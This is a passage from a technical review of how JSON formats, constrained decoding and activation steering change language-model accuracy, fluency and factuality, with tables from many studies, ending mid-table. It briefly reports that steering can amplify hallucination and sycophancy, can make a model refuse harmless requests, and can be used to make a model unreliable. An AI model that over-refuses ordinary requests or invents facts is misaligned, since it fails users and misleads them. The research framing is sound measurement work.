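Two results complicate the idea of spare capacity. First, Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same free-form accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot measure spare capacity. Sonnet did need far fewer tokens, a median of 94 against 665 on problems that both solved, which left it more room under the limit. Second, Sonnet's robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the full schema, it scored 60 and 63 percent, down from 93 percent in that experiment's original batch. Its other scores stayed stable, and Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's servers.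 Outsiders cannot check this, and the drop could still be a real effect of the format.

Under JSON, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, dropped from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 problems from the AIME, a math competition for high-school students. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, a difference that is not statistically significant. The model's 4-point drop on GPQA Diamond was not significant either. Pooling the two tests gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan did this after seeing the data, and the result is no longer significant when he adds a third, much harder test. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before its visible reply, the AIME score under JSON was 94.7 percent. These results are at best suggestive evidence that JSON slightly lowers the accuracy of strong models.

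Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They suggest that other differences between the experimental conditions may have produced some of the earlier results. Their finding is compatible with a real loss of accuracy on hard problems. On GSM8K, which is easy for all four of Fan's models, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points in either direction. Nearly half of the cells in *The Format Tax* also showed no significant effect.

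### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The studies share a remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried this with two calls to the model, one to answer the question with no mention of a format and one to put the answer into the required format. Compared with replying in the format directly, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Hidden reasoning before a formatted reply helped in 43 comparisons, with an average gain of 9.2 points, but hurt in 11. It did not close the gap in the writing test.

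These gains probably go beyond recovering lost accuracy, since Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions with two calls than it did in free-form text. The second call includes the question again, so the model in effect gets another attempt.

Fan put both phases into one reply, which closed 80 percent of the gap between the full schema and free-form text for Haiku and 87 percent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scored 58 percent, compared with 53 percent in free-form text, so the two-phase instructions may help by themselves.

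CRANE, a constrained decoding method that Banerjee and colleagues published in 2025, extends a restrictive grammar with rules that permit reasoning text, so the model can work through the problem before it produces the structured part. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a model whose grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, with no room for reasoning, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of a fixed depth can compute. The intuition is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each token it writes gives it another pass through them, so a grammar that permits only a short answer removes those extra passes. Reddy and colleagues note that approaches like CRANE offer no advantage when the structure has to begin with the first token, as it does in many calls to software tools.

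Their own method, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, avoids this by keeping the free-form draft outside the final output. Across four tests and six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, it raised the average share of replies that were both correct and valid from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model went from 15 to 39 percent.

The draft method recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model's drafts were correct 76.0 percent of the time. Ordinary constrained decoding scored 47.6 percent and the draft method 58.6 percent, recovering 39 percent of the loss. Across the six models, recovery ranged from 33 to 76 percent. In the four models for which Reddy and colleagues traced individual answers, the second stage preserved the correct answer in only 73 to 84 percent of correct drafts and corrected at most 3.3 percent of wrong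 ones.

Part of the benefit of drafting comes from the additional text. When both methods had 600 tokens in total, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 17.4 percent with a draft and 14.0 percent without. When the lengths were not matched, it scored 38.2 percent with a draft and 15.0 percent without.

### How much the decoder contributes

Reddy and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison as Lee and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. On MATH-500, describing the schema in the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 9 to 28. The table gives average losses in percentage points over six open-weight models in each study. The last two rows are averages of the figures for individual models.

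| Comparison | Cost of the request | Further cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, all formats and tests | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, JSON on MATH-500 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Reddy and colleagues, JSON on MATH-500 | 3.1 | 19.7 |

Matching the task and the format brings the two studies' results closer, but the accuracy lost to blocking still differs more than fourfold. Scoring may explain some of the difference. Reddy and colleagues' accuracies for blocking are identical to their strict scores, which require a valid format as well as a correct answer. But few of the constrained replies were invalid, so this can account for only a few points. Scoring that missed correct answers inside JSON could account for more, since Lee and colleagues found that such errors had a large effect on the same problems. Reddy and colleagues also used older models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families,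 which may lose more accuracy under an enforced format.

For ordinary JSON requirements on more recent models, the estimate by Lee and colleagues is the better guide because it covers more tasks and formats and credits a correct answer whatever its format. By that estimate, blocking causes roughly 30 to 40 percent of the accuracy loss and the request causes the rest. In older and smaller models, blocking may cause most of it. The request lowers accuracy partly by making the model do two tasks at once, but also because the model shortens its reasoning, answers before giving its reasons, or runs into a token limit. GPT-4o-mini's 19-point loss against matched prose is the clearest sign that reasoning and formatting compete directly, but it comes from one old model and 100 problems.

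Blocking matters much more when a grammar forbids something the model would normally write. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a decoder that checks types while a model writes TypeScript. The checker rejects some valid programs. Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3 percent of the HumanEval programming problems without the checker and 72.3 percent with it. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B fell from 35.7 to 32.0 percent.

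One problem asks for a count of even and odd palindromes. The model began to write a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it had not yet defined. TypeScript allows a function to be defined after the call, but the checker doesn't. The checker blocked "Palindrome" after "is", and the model ended up calling `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong results, the same kind of failure as the switch from `matrix_rank` to `matrix_power` in the PyTorch example.

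Biagiola and colleagues had models write files in TOML, a simple configuration format, and changed only the grammar. A complete grammar helped the weakest model most. Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3 to 48.1 percent, while an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.5 percent with or without it. They then forbade the optional space before the equals sign, which doesn't affect a file's meaning. The 80-billion-parameter model's score fell to 1.9 percent, mostly because it ran out of time. Qwen2.5-32B's score hardly changed, and banning comments harmed none of the models. The damage thus depends on how likely a model is to write the forbidden text when nothing prevents it.

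A developer can make the grammar complete or train the model to fit it. Biagiola and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for writing programs that the type checker accepts. Qwen2.5-32B's score with the checker rose from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below its 82.0 percent without the checker. The gap nearly closed for Gemma 2 2B, but mainly because its score without the checker fell.

*GrammarRL* describes a training method that needs no correct answers. The model writes several outputs under the grammar, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the grammar. An output scores well if the copy assigns it a high probability given the input and can also reconstruct the input from it. This training raised results by an average of 9.8 points over greedy constrained decoding in Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were translating into a written notation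 for sign language, classifying scientific abstracts and recognizing names. The training moves the model's natural continuation closer to the format, so the decoder has less to block. However, the main results include no unconstrained baseline, so some of the gain may come from the model getting better at the task. Changing the grammar also requires retraining.

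## Experiments with activation steering: fluency, relevance and facts

Activation steering changes the computation behind every token without blocking any, so it can cause errors anywhere in a reply, from clumsy phrases to invented facts. Most experiments compare the steered model with both the unsteered model and one given a plain instruction.

### Nineteen steering methods and a prompt

The broadest comparison so far is SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. They tested 19 methods of activation steering, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each of 500 target concepts, another language model wrote 72 pairs of training replies, one with the concept and one without. The steered models then answered everyday instructions mostly unrelated to the concept.

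Eleven of the suite's 15 metrics measure side effects. They cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, math, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of the metric's full range and average the eleven into a composite loss. A composite loss of 0.10 means an average drop of 10 points on a 100-point scale.

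No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of the two prompts without also causing more side effects. For methods with an adjustable strength, the composite loss generally grew with the effect. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, learns to imitate the effect of a written prompt and varies its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 out of 2 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite losses of 0.11 and 0.12.

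A-PSR beats prompting on the scoring system of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covers only the concept, relevance and fluency. This advantage disappears when the other side effects are also counted. The table shows some of the methods' scores on those three measures with the larger model. The judge scored each measure from 0 to 2, and the figures are averages over 50 concepts.

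| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| HyperSteer (a network generates the vector) | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
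| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the better prompt, another language model wrote a separate instruction for each concept. This prompt had a weaker effect than A-PSR but almost no side effects. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the result makes no sense, which probably explains why it reduced relevance so much. A-PSR had nearly the same effect as the fixed prompt but reduced relevance less than half as much. A developer who wants the concept to dominate every reply could therefore reasonably choose A-PSR and accept the side effects. Difference of means, the simplest and most familiar method, reduced relevance almost as much as it increased the concept's presence.

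The last column comes from a test on unfamiliar prompts, in which Yang and colleagues gave the models similar instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods still introduced the concept about as well as in English, but the replies were less relevant to the request. On the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. Difference of means lost 0.58 points of fluency in these languages, compared with 0.26 in English. A developer who tests a vector only in English could miss much of the damage.

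Averaging the eleven metrics with equal weights makes little difference to the main result. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8 percent of them no method beat the better prompt on both effect and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89 percent on the smaller model and 92 percent on the larger. Someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage may therefore find a steering method that does better than the prompt.

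The way Yang and colleagues chose steering strength probably favored steering. For each method, they picked the strength with the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency on the same questions they used for evaluation. They tried 14 strengths for most activation methods but only one setting for each prompt. Other choices may have worked against steering, since each method used the same strength for every concept and most methods acted only at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one.

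The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of error. In a check for AxBench, five people each scored 30 steered replies. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate. Averaging over thousands of replies removes random errors but not a consistent bias, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one method is better.

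### How quality falls as the strength rises

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured quality at a range of steering strengths in summarization, where facts can be checked against a source. They had thirteen open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors to steer the summaries toward or away from a topic, positive sentiment, toxic language or simple wording.

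GPT-5-mini scored a sample of 250 summaries from 0 to 1 on simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency. Positive steering strengths push toward simpler language and negative ones toward more complex language.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
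| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

At strengths between −1 and 1, the vector changed the style a great deal with little loss of quality. Quality dropped steeply beyond that range, and fluency fell by about half between strengths 1 and 2. Steering harder toward simple language also had no benefit, because the summaries had already reached their simplest at 0.5. At 5, the text was so broken that the judge no longer found it simple.

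According to Braun and colleagues, steered models first invent facts that suit the vector, such as happy events under a positive-sentiment vector, and at higher strengths repeat words associated with it. The table doesn't show this order, since fluency falls at least as fast as faithfulness above a strength of 1. The description comes from reading individual summaries, and it may fit sentiment vectors better than style vectors.

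Steering too strongly can also weaken the intended effect. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from double spacing to narcissism, at strengths from 1 to 20. For most of the behaviors, expression of the trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths.

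Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. These averages seem to cover every strength tried, including those at which the text collapsed, so they overstate the damage from a well-chosen strength. They better reflect what happens when someone applies a vector without tuning it.

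The right strength is hard to predict from the vector. Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, between how easily a behavior could be steered and the size of the gap between its positive and negative examples. But the amount of training data did matter for a vegan persona, where vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

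### Base models, instruction-tuned models and repetition

Macocco and colleagues found that the same steering methods can ruin a base model's text but barely affect that of its instruction-tuned version. They gave four small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, generic prompts such as "Describe a place" while steering them toward one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf. The three steering methods were Contrastive Activation Addition, Inference-Time Intervention and Linear AcT, which learns a linear map that makes activations on ordinary text resemble those on text about the concept.

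Steering the base models introduced the concept but sharply reduced fluency and relevance. Repetition caused much of the loss. Under Linear AcT with the concept "carrot", SmolLM3-3B wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and then repeated the sentence, an output that would get full marks if only the concept's presence were scored.

Steering the instruction-tuned models barely increased how often the concept appeared, and most replies were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Fluency and relevance stayed high because the steering had so little effect. High fluency in a steered instruction-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the vector preserves fluency, unless the vector also made the concept appear more often.

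SteerScope used only instruction-tuned models, and several of its methods had strong effects. This is most likely because those methods learn their intervention by gradient descent (adjusting it step by step to produce the target text), while Macocco and colleagues tested simpler ones. Difference of means also had a weak effect on SteerScope's larger Gemma model, even at its best strength.

The studies disagree about model size. Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew, while Braun and colleagues found that larger models were easier to steer and suffered less damage. The difference may come from the tasks. Braun and colleagues steered summaries, and any summary can be made more cheerful or simpler. Macocco and colleagues steered models toward concepts such as carrots, which don't belong in most answers to "Tell a secret". No study in this group covers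 the leading commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot access, so any claim that their text would be damaged less is a guess based on models of at most 70 billion parameters.

This kind of repetition also makes perplexity misleading. Macocco and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.3 for a text that only repeated "carrots are carrot". The well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.3, because it is short and unusual. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero.

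The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, worked better. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, and it had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It works because repetition is the main fault of current methods, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would catch subtler damage. Many earlier steering studies checked fluency only with perplexity, so their reports that the text stayed fluent should be rechecked.

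The LLM judge agreed well with human raters on whether the concept was present and on fluency, but less well on relevance, with a kappa of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In 176 of about 1,200 cases, the raters gave a reply 1 point for relevance and the judge gave it 2. Most of these replies elaborated on the instruction instead of carrying it out, for example by defining what a belief is when the prompt was "Explain a belief".

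### Facts in steered text

Steered text can read well and still be wrong. Braun and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B summarize a news article about Finnair after flight MH17 was destroyed over Ukraine. According to the unsteered summary, people criticized Finnair on social media, and it had to take back a claim that it did not fly over Ukraine. With a positive-sentiment vector at strength 1.5, the summary reported that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". It also reported that Finnair expressed sympathy to Singapore Airlines, which it described as an alliance partner. MH17 was a Malaysia Airlines flight, and Singapore Airlines belongs to a different alliance from Finnair. The sentences are mostly grammatical, and a reader who hadn't seen the article would have little reason to doubt the praise.

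To find out how common such errors are, Braun and colleagues counted contradictions with the source in 25 news summaries per setting.

| Model | Sentiment vector, −1.5 | No steering | Sentiment vector, +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Steering toward complex language at the same strength gave 7 contradictions in the smaller model and 2 in the larger. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering sentiment is riskier than steering style, because a model steered to write cheerfully about a grim article can do so only by making something up. This is plausible, but the counts are too small to show it. Even the rise from 4 to 10 could be chance, though the sentiment counts rose in both models and in both directions, which is some evidence against chance.

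In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately Llama models answered knowledge questions when steered with Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one idea. A user describes a behavior in words, and the tool picks which features to change and by how much. The researchers requested 14 behaviors, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while the models reasoned through 171 questions from MMLU, three for each subject.

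| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence (1–5) | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: behavior (1–5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence (1–5) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behavior (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

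Auto Steer changed behavior more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger, compared with no steering. The loss varied widely with the behavior. The 8B model scored 61 percent when steered to be concise, but only 25 percent when steered to be educational, the score expected from guessing among four options. Prompting did not lower accuracy, so the requested behaviors are compatible with correct answers.

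Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts reasoning as well as wording, because less coherent replies were more often wrong, with a correlation of about 0.3. But they also counted a reply as wrong if it did not mark its final answer in the required way, and those replies were often incoherent. Some of the measured drop in accuracy may therefore come from garbled text, even where the model could still have picked the right option. They also tested only the tool's default steering strength. A lower strength might have preserved more accuracy, as it preserved more faithfulness in the summaries.

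Steering can also raise accuracy when it targets a specific source of error. Language models often classify an argument as valid or invalid by whether its conclusion sounds true. For example, if the premises are that all things with fins live in the desert and that dolphins have fins, a model may reject the conclusion that dolphins live in the desert, even though it follows. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the activations a model would have if letters replaced the content words, as in "All A are B". They then blended these predictions into the middle layers of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

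The main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. On English syllogisms, steering raised the average score from 58.1 to 97.0. Chain-of-thought prompting reached 72.0, and fine-tuning reached 95.9, close to steering. The gain was smaller in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where the average rose from 52.0 to 68.4.

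Part of this gain may come from the small networks rather than from better reasoning by the models. During training, the networks learned to move each argument toward abstract examples with the same validity and away from examples with the opposite validity. They could therefore have learned to classify arguments as valid or invalid themselves and pass the result to the model. The method is also poorly suited to questions of fact, such as where dolphins live, because it is designed to suppress content. A developer would want to switch it on only for tasks that call for pure logic.

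### Side effects on behavior nobody targeted

Steering with a vector for one property may also change other properties related to it inside the model. Braun and colleagues found little of this in their summaries. Steering for topic, sentiment or simplicity left the other measured properties almost unchanged until the text began to degrade. Steering for toxicity, however, also made the sentiment more negative. Steering for negative sentiment did not make the summaries more toxic, since text can be negative without being toxic.

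However, their tests covered only four properties of style and content. SteerScope used a wider set of metrics, and its results are less reassuring. Some weak interventions raised the smaller Gemma model's MMLU score above its unsteered level, but reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect therefore depended on the vector's direction and would not have come from just any small disturbance. Yang and colleagues infer that certain concepts are entangled with the abilities that MMLU tests.

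A method's good result on one side effect is also a poor guide to its results on the others. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each metric, the rankings agreed only partly, though more on the larger model than on the smaller one. The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, in particular, correlated weakly or negatively with most other metrics. A developer who checks only fluency and general knowledge could therefore release a steered model that refuses ordinary users' harmless requests.

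Some evidence of the same problem comes from a commercial model. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered features of Claude 3 Sonnet to reduce social bias. According to Sprejer and colleagues, the steering unpredictably affected behavior it did not target and reduced coherence at extreme strengths.

Steering can also make replies more alike. Macocco and colleagues found that the more strongly a method brought in a concept, the more its replies resembled one another. Some similarity is unavoidable if every reply has to mention the same concept, such as carrots, but part of it came from replies that only repeated the word. Checking replies one at a time would miss a loss of variety among the other replies, because each could be fine by itself.

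### Where steering does better than its rivals

Steering did best at removing toxic language. Macocco and colleagues gave their models prompts meant to provoke toxic replies, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning, often by a wide margin. The prompting method used ten different requests for harmless or polite text. Steering also reduced toxicity at least mildly in the instruction-tuned models, although it had almost failed to introduce new concepts in them.

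This result is weak evidence about the quality of the cleaned-up replies. The toxicity judge was instructed to ignore relevance and coherence, so a reply that had collapsed into harmless repetition would count as a success. The relevance judge often returned no score for these replies because of its own safety training. Braun and colleagues could not test toxicity removal because their unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity. They found that adding toxicity by steering alone was nearly impossible without wrecking the text. Llama 3.2 1B produced loops of swear words when steered strongly enough to overcome its safety training.

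Bas and Novak found that steering matched or slightly beat prompting on personality traits and on undesirable tendencies such as sycophancy, but did much worse on roles that require knowledge.

| Target | Steered Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable tendencies | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

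These results suggest that a vector can shift how a model speaks but cannot supply facts about a person's life. Naming Marie Curie in a prompt cues the model to recall what it has learned about her, but a vector for her general manner apparently does not. Steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting on hallucination, one of the tendencies it amplified most. Steering is therefore useful for studying how models invent facts, but it also gives anyone with access to the activations an easy way to make a model unreliable.

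Steering also has an advantage in small models that follow instructions poorly. On news summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, a prompt for positive sentiment raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. A steering vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, but quality suffers at the higher strength. In larger models, Braun and colleagues found the two methods about equally effective, and prompting did almost no harm to the text.

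The best results in their experiments came from combining a prompt with a steering vector. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B needed a strength of only 0.5 to shift sentiment by about half a point, compared with about 1.5 for the vector alone. At the same strength, the combination damages the text more than steering alone, but it achieves the same effect at a lower strength, where the text is still sound. Sprejer and colleagues kept Auto Steer at its default strength when they added a prompt, so they could not benefit from a lower strength, and accuracy stayed 11 points below the unsteered level in the 8B model and 6 to 7 points below it in the 70B model.

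## Why activation steering breaks text, and which repairs help

Activation steering can damage text in several ways at once, and the damaged text rarely shows which one was responsible. Researchers can find out by testing repairs that each remove one suspected cause. If a repair restores the text and the steering still works as well as before, the cause it removed probably contributed. Checking the steering effect is necessary because a repair that weakens the steering will also improve the text.

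Activation steering may break text for four main reasons. It may push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, or it may be applied to tokens that did not need it. The steering vector may contain features unrelated to the target. Small errors may also build up as the model continues from its own text.

### Activations outside their natural range

During training, later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers produce from real text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering with a randomly drawn vector has zero probability of producing an activation that exactly matches that of any real prompt. Prompts can only produce isolated points in a continuous space, and nearly every shift misses all of them. But the theorem holds for small shifts as well as large ones, and weak steering usually leaves text intact, as it did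 in the summaries by Braun and colleagues. The damage must therefore depend on how far the activation moves and in what direction.

Adding a vector changes both the direction of an activation and its length, or norm. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, one for chess and one for everything else, and starts at (0, 10). Its concept score is the cosine of its angle to the chess direction, which here is the first coordinate divided by the length. An experimenter can reach a score of 0.7 by adding a vector or by rotating the activation:

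| Change | Result | Length | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 |
| Add 9.8 toward chess | (9.8, 10) | 14 | 0.7 |
| Rotate toward chess | (7, 7.1) | 10 | 0.7 |
| Rotate and lengthen by 20% | (8.4, 8.6) | 12 | 0.7 |

The formula for the rotation is:

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

Here r is the original length, γ is the target score, s is the steering direction scaled to length one, and u is the direction of the part of h at right angles to s. Addition leaves that part at 10 but makes the activation 40 percent longer. Rotation keeps the length and shrinks that part to 7.1. Adding a fixed amount also turns some tokens' activations further than others. Adding 9.8 gives a score of 0.89 if the activation starts at (0, 5), but only 0.44 if it starts at (0, 20).

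*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared these operations in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes that read only an activation's direction identified the concept about as well as probes that read the whole activation, while probes that read only the norm did little better than chance. Restoring the original norm after a fixed addition barely changed the results, but increasing the norm after a strong rotation helped. At a target score of 0.7, a 20 percent increase cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the effect on the target behavior by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

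Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong concept displaces other information when the length is fixed, as it does in the example. That doesn't explain why the norm mattered so little after a fixed addition. One possible reason is that the first token of a prompt has an unusual norm in Llama and Qwen models. If that norm is very large, a fixed addition hardly turns the activation, while rotation to a set angle turns it as far as it turns any other activation. The study did not test this explanation. Its perplexity figures measure how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia passages, not how fluently it writes.

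Another repair limits how strongly the activation can point along the steering vector. If v has length one and the projection is p = h′·v, clamping replaces p with the nearest value in a permitted range:

h″ = h′ + (clamp(p) − p)v

With an upper limit of 5, clamping moves (9.8, 10) back to (5, 10). Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combined clamping with norm restoration and a logit penalty on repeated tokens. When they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic text, these repairs reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds. Because they applied all three at once, we can't tell how much each contributed, and the penalty would reduce repetition whatever its cause. The steering strength was the same in both conditions, but clamping may have weakened its effect, and they didn't report toxicity for this comparison.

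*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) tests the natural-range explanation most directly. It uses a diffusion model trained on natural activations to move each steered activation back toward typical ones while preserving its meaning. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model, this improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent. The comparison covers a range of steering strengths, so weaker steering alone does not explain the gain.

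### A limit set by the data

In-Distribution Steering chooses a separate strength for each token from the natural range itself. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behavior, and compress them to a few dimensions. The method then uses the largest α that satisfies:

d(h + αv) ≤ ε

The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far an activation lies from the center of that collection, giving less weight to directions in which natural activations vary more. The limit ε is set so that 95 percent of the collected activations fall within it. Since d² − ε² has the form aα² + bα + c, the method sets the steering strength α to the larger root, α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a. If no strength brings the activation inside the limit, the method uses α = −b / 2a, which brings it as close as possible.

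Vogels and colleagues compared this with fixed strengths and with MERA, a 2025 method that pushes each token only as far as a preset threshold. The table shows averages over three open-ended tasks and six models. The steering effect is 1 if steering corrects every off-target reply, and negative if it spoils more replies than it corrects.

| Method | Steering effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.54 | 4.7 |
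| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA broke down on only the refusal task. Its perplexity reached 27.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering, and some replies degenerated into repeated fragments. Both methods adapt their strength to each token, so adaptation alone does not protect the text. However, Vogels and colleagues set MERA's threshold on a spam-detection dataset, and a better threshold might have prevented the collapse.

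On the refusal task, however, steering at a fixed strength of 1 had lower perplexity than In-Distribution Steering in all six models and a stronger effect in three. In-Distribution Steering's advantage came from the other two tasks, where fixed steering had little effect. The study supports limiting steering strength to keep activations within their natural range, but it measures text quality only by perplexity.

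### Tokens that need no push

A vector against toxicity usually acts on every token, including those in a harmless sentence about the weather. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate (the method is called DSAS) that decides how much each token needs:

h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

T is any steering method, and g is a number from 0 to 1. For ordinary addition, the formula reduces to h′ = h + g(h)·αv. At each layer, a simple classifier trained on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences computes g.

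The researchers tested the gate with three steering methods on three models. For each combination, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5 percent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 percent. The gate reduced toxicity further in all nine combinations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, Contrastive Activation Addition lowered the toxicity score from 29.4 percent to 14.2 percent without the gate and to 9.8 percent with it. Since the limits on damage were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that some of the usual damage comes from unnecessary steering.

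The gate does not repair text where it allows steering. In one demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas. A fairy tale about an old man in a forest turned into a remark about programming without the gate, but continued normally with it. When the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, however, one gated method produced a garbled sentence about text files. Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU would not detect this failure, because the gate stays mostly closed on their neutral text.

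Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use a threshold in place of a gradual gate. They gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that made it dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. A classifier trained on good and bad replies supplies a direction v of length one and a threshold m. If a token's projection p = h·v is at least m, the method leaves the token alone. Otherwise it applies one of two corrections:

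Target method: h′ = h + (s − p)v

Mirror method: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v

The target method moves every token below the threshold to the same projection s. The mirror method moves tokens more if they are further below the threshold, and at α = 1 it reflects them to the other side. The table shows the best settings according to an LLM judge's scores, which run from 0 to 100.

| | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
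|---|---|---|---|
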